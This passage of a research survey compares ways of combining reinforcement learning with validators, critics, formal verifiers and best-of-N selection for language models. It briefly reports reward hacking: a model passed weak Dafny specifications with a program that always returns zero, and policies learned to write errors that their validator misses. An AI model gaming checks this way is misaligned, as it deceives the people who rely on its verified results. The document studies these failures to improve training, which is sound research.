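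In training, self-distillation did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500 when the policy was told only whether its draft was correct than when it also received written criticism. In the planning experiments of Stechly and colleagues, by contrast, adding an explanation to a rejection helped little. One possible reason for the difference is that revisions made with an explanation contain better reasoning for the policy to learn from, whereas at inference time a single correct answer is enough.

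Ordinary RL on the whole exchange, which rewarded both drafts and revisions, did not have the same effect. The revisions improved, but on most tasks the first drafts were little better than after plain RL. Rewriting the prompt in response to feedback, without changing the weights, beat plain RL on one creative-writing test but barely helped on the puzzles.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train without scores. The policy learns to write answers that match a given piece of feedback, and at test time the user supplies praise as the desired feedback. In the ideal case,

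probability of an answer given the praise ∝ base probability × chance that the answer would earn that praise

If the critic praises every correct answer and no others, this is the distribution you get by sampling the base model until an exact checker accepts an answer. Luo and colleagues report that a first version matched or beat GRPO in pilot experiments. But the formula itself only reweights the base model's answers, as best-of-N and RL with a KL penalty do.

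### How much depends on the critic

A later test by another group found a much smaller benefit from feedback modelling. In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 4,000 mathematics problems, with GPT-4o as the critic, and averaged their accuracy over eight tests. With Qwen2.5-7B, feedback modelling scored 39.1%, compared with 39.6% for plain GRPO. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it scored 62.8%, compared with 61.2% for GRPO. Li and colleagues were testing their own rival method, so they may have tuned feedback modelling less carefully than its inventors did. Still, the large gains on puzzles may not carry over to varied mathematics problems.

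MulFeRL uses a critic only when all eight attempts at a question fail, because plain GRPO learns nothing from such a group. The critic summarises what went wrong, the policy writes eight new attempts with this advice, and the system can repeat this once. If only some of the new attempts are correct, GRPO can learn from the new group. If all eight are correct, a separate objective contrasts them with the failed group. In the paper that introduced it, MulFeRL averaged 46.3% with Qwen2.5-7B and 68.4% with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, about 7 points above GRPO with both models.

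Li and colleagues also varied the critic used to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Plain GRPO, which uses no critic, reached an average accuracy of 61.2% when the model gave one answer without criticism.

| Critic during training | Feedback modelling | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.4 | 61.3 |
| The base model itself | 59.7 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.4 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 62.8 | 68.4 |

With a weak critic, feedback modelling was worse than using no criticism. MulFeRL did better, probably because it never trains the policy to imitate the critic and updates the weights only when some new attempts match the answer key. With the base model as its own critic, it still scored 4.4 points higher than GRPO. So a model's own criticism can be useful in training if a more reliable check determines which revisions the model learns from.

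In tests by Li and colleagues, repeated criticism from GPT-4o at inference time raised every trained model's accuracy on TheoremQA, whose questions require applying theorems. The improvement levelled off in later rounds, as it had in *Feedback Friction*.

### Error messages from a program verifier

A formal verifier can serve as a critic that applies fixed rules. In Dafny, a programming language, the developer states what a program must do, and a verifier tries to prove that the program does it. If the proof fails, the verifier reports which condition it could not prove. Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), used this feedback for RL and used Lean, a similar tool, for repeated inference.

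The thesis's RL experiments used Qwen models in Dafny, while its inference experiments used GPT-5.3 Codex in Lean, so the results can't show which approach works better. The thesis also describes RL with repeated attempts as raising the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%, but these figures come from different models and measure different things. The 9.7% is the average reward, including partial credit, of a 7-billion-parameter model with one attempt. The 31.1% is the share of tasks that a 30-billion-parameter model solved in up to four attempts.

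A fairer comparison uses the same 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, before and after RL. It could make four attempts at each task and saw the verifier's messages after each failure. It solved 5.4% of the held-out tasks before RL and 31.1% after. Some of this gain came from learning the required output format, since the system couldn't read about 70% of the model's answers at first and only 1–2% were unreadable by the end.

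RL mostly taught the model to write a correct program on the first attempt, and the error messages did little to help it repair failed ones. Tan examined 320 held-out runs logged during training. The model solved 87 on the first attempt and only 3 of the remaining 233 later, so repair raised the success rate from 27.2% to 28.1%. In the training runs that began with a failure, the model's later changes were often empty or nearly empty. The reward may have contributed, because it fell from 1 point for a solution on the first attempt to 0.75³, or 0.42, for one on the fourth.

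Even an exact verifier can accept a useless program if the specification is weak. In an earlier run with Qwen2.5-7B, RL raised the average held-out reward from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found that the model was exploiting gaps in the tasks. One specification required only that the result be zero or more, so a program that always returned zero passed. The verifier would have accepted the same program if it had been used to pick among attempts. Tan later removed about half of the 2,334 tasks in the full benchmark because the tasks were too easy or their specifications were unfaithful or gave too much away.

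In Lean, GPT-5.3 Codex made better use of the messages. With up to five repairs, it solved 12 of 26 tasks that a simpler system had failed to solve. A larger system solved 18 by splitting proofs into smaller goals, looking up relevant theorems and deciding when to abandon an approach, but it made many more calls to the model and the verifier. In an early version of the system, adding a repair loop raised the number of solved tasks from 7 to 14, though it also gave the model more attempts.

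The larger system did not help on every kind of proof. On 30 tasks from a cryptography library, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 5 when it worked directly with Lean's tools and 2 when the system split the proofs into smaller goals. Tan found that the system often spent its budget on smaller goals that led to no repairable proof, and the verifier's messages could not reveal that the original split was a mistake.

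## Do reinforcement learning and a validator add up?

Using a validator on an RL-trained model often works better than either method alone, but the combined gain is usually smaller than the sum of the two separate gains. RL makes correct answers more frequent, which helps the validator. It can also make the model's answers more alike, so extra samples give the validator few new answers to choose from.

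### Varied errors and repeated errors

Suppose a base model has a 40% chance of answering any question correctly, and two different RL runs each raise its accuracy to 60%. After the first run, the model has a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every question, and its errors still vary. After the second, it answers the same 60% of questions correctly every time and repeats the same wrong answer to each of the others. The imperfect validator in the table accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the system resamples until the validator accepts an answer. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

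| Model | One answer | Best of 4, perfect validator | Resampling, imperfect validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 87 | 75 |
| After RL, varied errors | 60 | 97 | 87 |
| After RL, repeated errors | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With either validator, the base model beats the model that repeats its errors, so a developer who planned to use a validator would have been better off without the second RL run.

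The first run helps, but even there the gains in percentage points don't add up. RL alone adds 20 points and the imperfect validator alone adds 35, but together they add 47 rather than 55, because accuracy can't go above 100%. The odds of a correct answer are a fairer test, and measured that way the gains don't overlap. RL multiplies the odds by 2.25, the validator by 4.5, and both together by about 10, which is the product of the two.

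The gains can also overlap if the same validator supplies the RL reward. If the policy learns to write errors that the validator misses, and the validator comes to accept 50% of wrong answers, resampling raises the 60% model only to 73%, slightly below what the base model reaches with the original validator. In the digit experiment by Moya and colleagues, the validator accepted almost all of the trained model's wrong answers, so using it again to choose among that model's answers would have helped very little.

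### Picking from a model before and after RL

Suvarna and colleagues' command-line results allow a rough test, because GLM-5.2 picked among runs by Qwen3.5-9B and, separately, among runs by its RL-trained version, Tmax-9B. On TBLite, RL alone multiplied the odds of success by 1.7, and GLM-5.2's picks alone multiplied them by 2.5. If the gains were independent, the combination would score 76%, which matches the actual result. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the same calculation predicts 57%, but the combination scored about 47%, only 3 points more than GLM-5.2's picks from the base model's runs. The calculation treats all tasks as equally hard, and Terminal-Bench is small, so the size of the overlap between the two gains is uncertain.

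Lost variety doesn't explain the Terminal-Bench result, because RL raised the score with a perfect validator there. GLM-5.2 recovered a smaller share of the gap after RL, possibly because the trained model's failures were harder to recognise. RL also added little in WebGPT when a reward model picked from each model's answers.

Other experiments do suggest a loss of variety. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) applied ordinary RL to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on programming problems. On HumanEval, which they did not use for training, pass@16 fell from 61.6% to 59.8%, a drop of only about three problems.

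*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) reports a larger loss on GPU programs that had to be correct and faster than a reference version. GPT-OSS-120B had already been trained with RL on 80 such tasks. On five new tasks, a single sample succeeded 53.3% of the time, and a set of 16 samples almost always included a success. After one to five more RL steps on those five tasks, the success rate was 30.6%. Barnes attributes the drop to a collapse in the variety of the model's samples. However, the procedure was supposed to keep the best checkpoint, including the starting one, so the score should not have fallen below 53.3%. Part of the drop may come from a difference in how the two figures were measured.

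### One model that solves and checks

RL produces thousands of solutions with labels saying whether they are correct, which is just what a developer needs to train a validator. RL^V, the method that Sareen and colleagues propose, uses them to train the same model for both jobs:

total objective = RL objective + λ × checking objective

The checking objective trains the model on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The model learns to give a "Yes" or "No" verdict, as GenRM does, but without a written check. At inference, each solution's vote is weighted by the model's probability of "Yes" for it. The method needs no second model in memory and no extra training samples.

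With 512 samples per problem on MATH500, RL^V was 4% more accurate than the same RL algorithm without the checking objective, and it needed up to 32 times fewer samples to reach the same accuracy. On physics questions from GPQA, the gain was over 10%. The gain claimed in the abstract is more than 20% on MATH, far above the 4% in this comparison.

The ordinary RL model in the comparison also weighted its votes by its own verdicts, but it had not been trained to check solutions. A model without that training judges poorly. When the checking objective had little weight, the model's verdicts were right about 50% of the time on an even mix of right and wrong solutions, which is no better than chance. Weighting votes by such verdicts should give much the same result as a plain vote, so the 4% is probably close to what a trained validator adds to voting.

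Sareen and colleagues also tested how much RL still mattered with a good validator available. They used the validator from RL^V to weight votes among solutions by the original Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With a single answer, this base model scored 34.1% and the RL^V model 58.6%. With many samples and the same validator, the base model came close to the RL^V model. Most of RL's gain therefore overlapped with the gain from validated sampling, even though the validator had learned from the RL-trained model's solutions, not the base model's.

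Joint training can also make the solver worse. With GRPO, raising λ improved verdict accuracy from about 50% to 80%, but single-answer accuracy fell from about 54% to 35%. With Leave-One-Out PPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average of the others in its group, single-answer accuracy was highest when λ was about 1, and the verdicts were also good at that setting.

### Does learning to check improve solving?

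In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right, not for solving the problems. A program determined which solutions were right by comparing them with the answer key. The training data held equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and left out questions on which every attempt had failed.

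They compared this with ordinary RL on solving and with a schedule that alternated between the two. The table shows single-answer accuracy in percent, averaged over six mathematics tests.

| Model | Trained to solve | Trained to check | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 20.2 | 21.7 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.9 | 38.4 | 40.3 |

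The models trained to check also wrote shorter solutions. The 7-billion-parameter one used about a quarter as many tokens as its counterpart trained to solve. Chen and colleagues think it had learned to detect errors as it worked, and so did less unnecessary rechecking. They support this with a test in which GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into half-finished solutions, and the model trained to check recovered from them more often.

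The comparison may overstate the benefit of checking, because the ordinary RL runs seem weak. On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.9% after training to solve and 74.7% after training to check. Talwar and colleagues measured 73.1% for the same model without further training, and 75.4% at low temperature. Sampling settings differ between the studies, but neither kind of training clearly improved on the starting model on this test.

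The evidence that solving and checking are separate skills is stronger for small models. Training to solve hardly changed the smallest model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions (from 45.6% to 46.0%), while training to check raised it to 62.3%. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the two kinds of training led to almost the same accuracy, 68.8% and 69.5%.

Training a model to check solutions also made its verdicts useful at inference. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way, adding its own verdicts to a majority vote raised accuracy on MATH500 from 55.2% to 56.4%. For the version trained to solve problems, adding its verdicts lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 53.0%.

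### Training for the selection step

Ordinary RL trains a policy as if the user will see a single sample. Chow and colleagues instead train it on the reward of the answer that the validator picks from N samples (best-of-N). An attempt that differs from the others can then be worthwhile even if it often fails, because the validator needs only one good answer to pick.

If the validator is perfect and answers are either right or wrong, one version of the method learns only from correct answers that best-of-N returns. It multiplies the update for each by

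weight = N × w^(N−1) × (1 − w) / (1 − w^N)

where w is the chance that a single answer to this question is wrong. With N = 16, a correct answer to a question that the policy solves half the time gets a weight of only 0.0002, because 16 attempts almost always include a success already. The weight is 0.40 for a question that the policy solves 10% of the time and 0.93 for one that it solves 1% of the time. Training therefore concentrates on questions where another correct answer would make a difference.

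This version raised the Gemma model's pass@16 on HumanEval from 61.6% to 67.1%, whereas ordinary RL had lowered it. A related version raised pass@32 on MATH from 60.0% to 67.0%.

With an imperfect validator, the policy also has to avoid wrong answers that the validator would prefer. Chow and colleagues therefore had a learned validator pick the answer during training and rewarded that pick based on the answer key. On MATH, training raised best-of-32 accuracy with that validator from 26.8% to 30.8%, and single-answer accuracy from about 22% to 26%. The validator added nearly 5 points both before and after training, so in this case the gains from the validator and from training added up.

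This result depended on using the same validator in training and at inference. Policies trained for a perfect validator did substantially worse when the learned validator picked the answer, while the policy trained with the learned validator gained little in pass@32. Ordinary RL with the learned validator's score as the reward also did poorly, probably because the policy exploited the validator's errors.

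*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a system that can combine several attempts into a new answer. Its method, ParaGator, trains the first stage for pass@k, which favours varied attempts, and the second stage for the accuracy of the final answer. The paper reports better results than existing methods of this kind.

### A validator that keeps up with the policy

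DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, uses a validator throughout. Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) first had experts grade proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and trained a validator by RL to list a proof's faults and predict its grade. A validator can predict the right grade while listing faults that aren't in the proof, so they trained a second model to check whether the listed faults were real. Adding the second model's score to the validator's reward raised the average quality of the validator's analyses, as judged by the second model, from 0.85 to 0.96, without making the grades less accurate.

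The validator then supplied the reward for training the policy. At first, the policy tended to call its own proofs correct even when the validator easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore made it grade each proof it wrote, and set

reward = 0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × accuracy of self-grade × quality of self-analysis

A worthless proof can earn a reward of up to 0.24 if the policy grades it 0, but earns nothing if the policy grades it 1. A correct proof with a correct grade and a good analysis earns the full reward of 1.

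As the policy improved, its errors became harder for the validator to find. To get new training labels, the researchers ran the validator many times on each proof and had the second model confirm the faults it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human graders entirely.

At inference, the final model both writes and checks proofs. It writes 64 proofs of a problem and 64 analyses of each, keeps the best proofs, and rewrites each one eight times, using a different analysis each time, which produces 512 new proofs per round. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. Expert graders found that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition.

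These results show that training with a validator and searching with one can together reach a very high level of performance. They don't show how much each contributed, because the researchers did not run the same search with the model from before RL. In a smaller test on 31 Olympiad-level problems, the proofs selected using the model's own grades scored higher than its average proof, so selection still helped after RL. The researchers scored that test with their own validator, which they had also used to train the model.

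### Can the same validator pick answers and supply rewards?

A selector only has to put the best answer first, but a reward model also has to tell mediocre answers from bad ones, because RL trains the policy on every answer in a group. The gaps between the reward model's scores also affect how fast the policy learns.

In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) scored the same code validators on both selection and reward. Each validator read lists of two to five programs for the same problem, without running them. Exactly one program in each list was fully correct. The selection score was the share of lists on which the validator picked that program. The reward score was Kendall's τ, which compares the validator's ranking of the whole list with the ranking by true pass rate. It is 100 for a perfect order and 0 for an uninformative one.

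The full training recipe was best for both uses on average. With 14 billion parameters, it gave a selection score of 80.5% and a τ of 52. Venkatkrishna and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time:

- **Long reasoning before the verdict** mattered most for large validators. Replacing it with brief reasoning cost the 14-billion-parameter validator 26 points in selection and 23 in ranking, compared with 9 and 11 for the 1.5-billion-parameter one.
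- **Learning from its own fresh verdicts**, instead of a fixed set collected beforehand, mattered most for small validators. Without it, selection fell by 23 points at the smallest size and 7 at the largest. On ordinary test lists, the largest validator lost 5.5 points in selection but 9 in ranking.
- **Learning from wrong verdicts** as well as right ones was worth about 12.6 points in selection at every size. Its value for ranking grew from 7 points to 11.

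The best choice differed mainly on lists where the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of the tests. For these lists, Venkatkrishna and colleagues recommend training a large validator with DPO on fixed data if it will pick one program, and on its own correct verdicts if it will rank them all. Both methods use much less compute than the full recipe and are about as accurate on these lists. Across all lists, DPO on the largest validator used about a fifth as much compute per training step as the full recipe.

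The study did not train a policy with these validators, so τ is only a stand-in for their usefulness as a reward. τ also predicted how well the validators selected programs. When they picked among 16 programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, 37 pairs of validators differed clearly in accuracy. The τ scores predicted the better validator in all 37 pairs, and the selection scores did so in 35. The study is therefore good evidence about how to train a code validator, but weak evidence that selecting programs and rewarding a policy require different validators.

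### Training the selection into the weights

A developer can also train a model to write the kind of answer that best-of-N would return, so that users need only one sample. BoNBoN, the training method of Gui and colleagues, uses both the best and the worst of N samples. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, describe two other methods, BOND and variational best-of-N, as equivalent. These train the policy to match the best-of-N distribution. For scores without ties, the formula for that distribution implies that the policy should maximise

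average of log Q − KL divergence from the base model / (N − 1)

where Q is again the answer's percentile among base-model answers. This is RL with a KL penalty, with log Q as the reward and β = 1/(N − 1). For N = 16, β is about 0.07. Moving an answer from the median to the 90th percentile raises this reward by 0.59, while moving it from the 90th to the 99th adds only 0.10, so training mainly removes poor answers.

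The saving at inference requires more computation in training, because the developer needs many samples per prompt to find the best one or estimate Q. Repeating the process multiplies its effect, so two perfect rounds with N = 16 would give the same distribution as best-of-256, and three would match best-of-4,096. Yang and colleagues prove that repeating it indefinitely, without keeping the model close to the base model, leads to a policy that no other can beat more than half the time according to the scorer. They also offer a method that approximates this policy with less sampling.

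However, imitation is imperfect and may lose much of the gain on new questions. Uesato and colleagues' experiment on school mathematics gives a rough idea of how much, because one of their RL runs trained the model on its own best-of-96 solutions. For the model with five examples in its prompt, a single answer after this training achieved 86% of the error reduction that the scorer got from 96 samples. For the model that had already trained on written solutions, the figure was only 38%. Part of the shortfall comes from the weighted vote, which the training did not imitate.

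A system that returns one answer without scoring it also can't draw more samples for a hard question or withhold a doubtful answer. Developers can keep the validator for these purposes and even use it to pick from the new model's answers, but this second selection adds less. If the new model perfectly imitates best-of-16 selection, its answers outscore a fresh base-model answer 94.1% of the time, and picking the best of 16 of them raises this only to 99.6%. If the validator is flawed, the second selection may even lower true quality, because it is equivalent to picking the best of 256 base-model answers.
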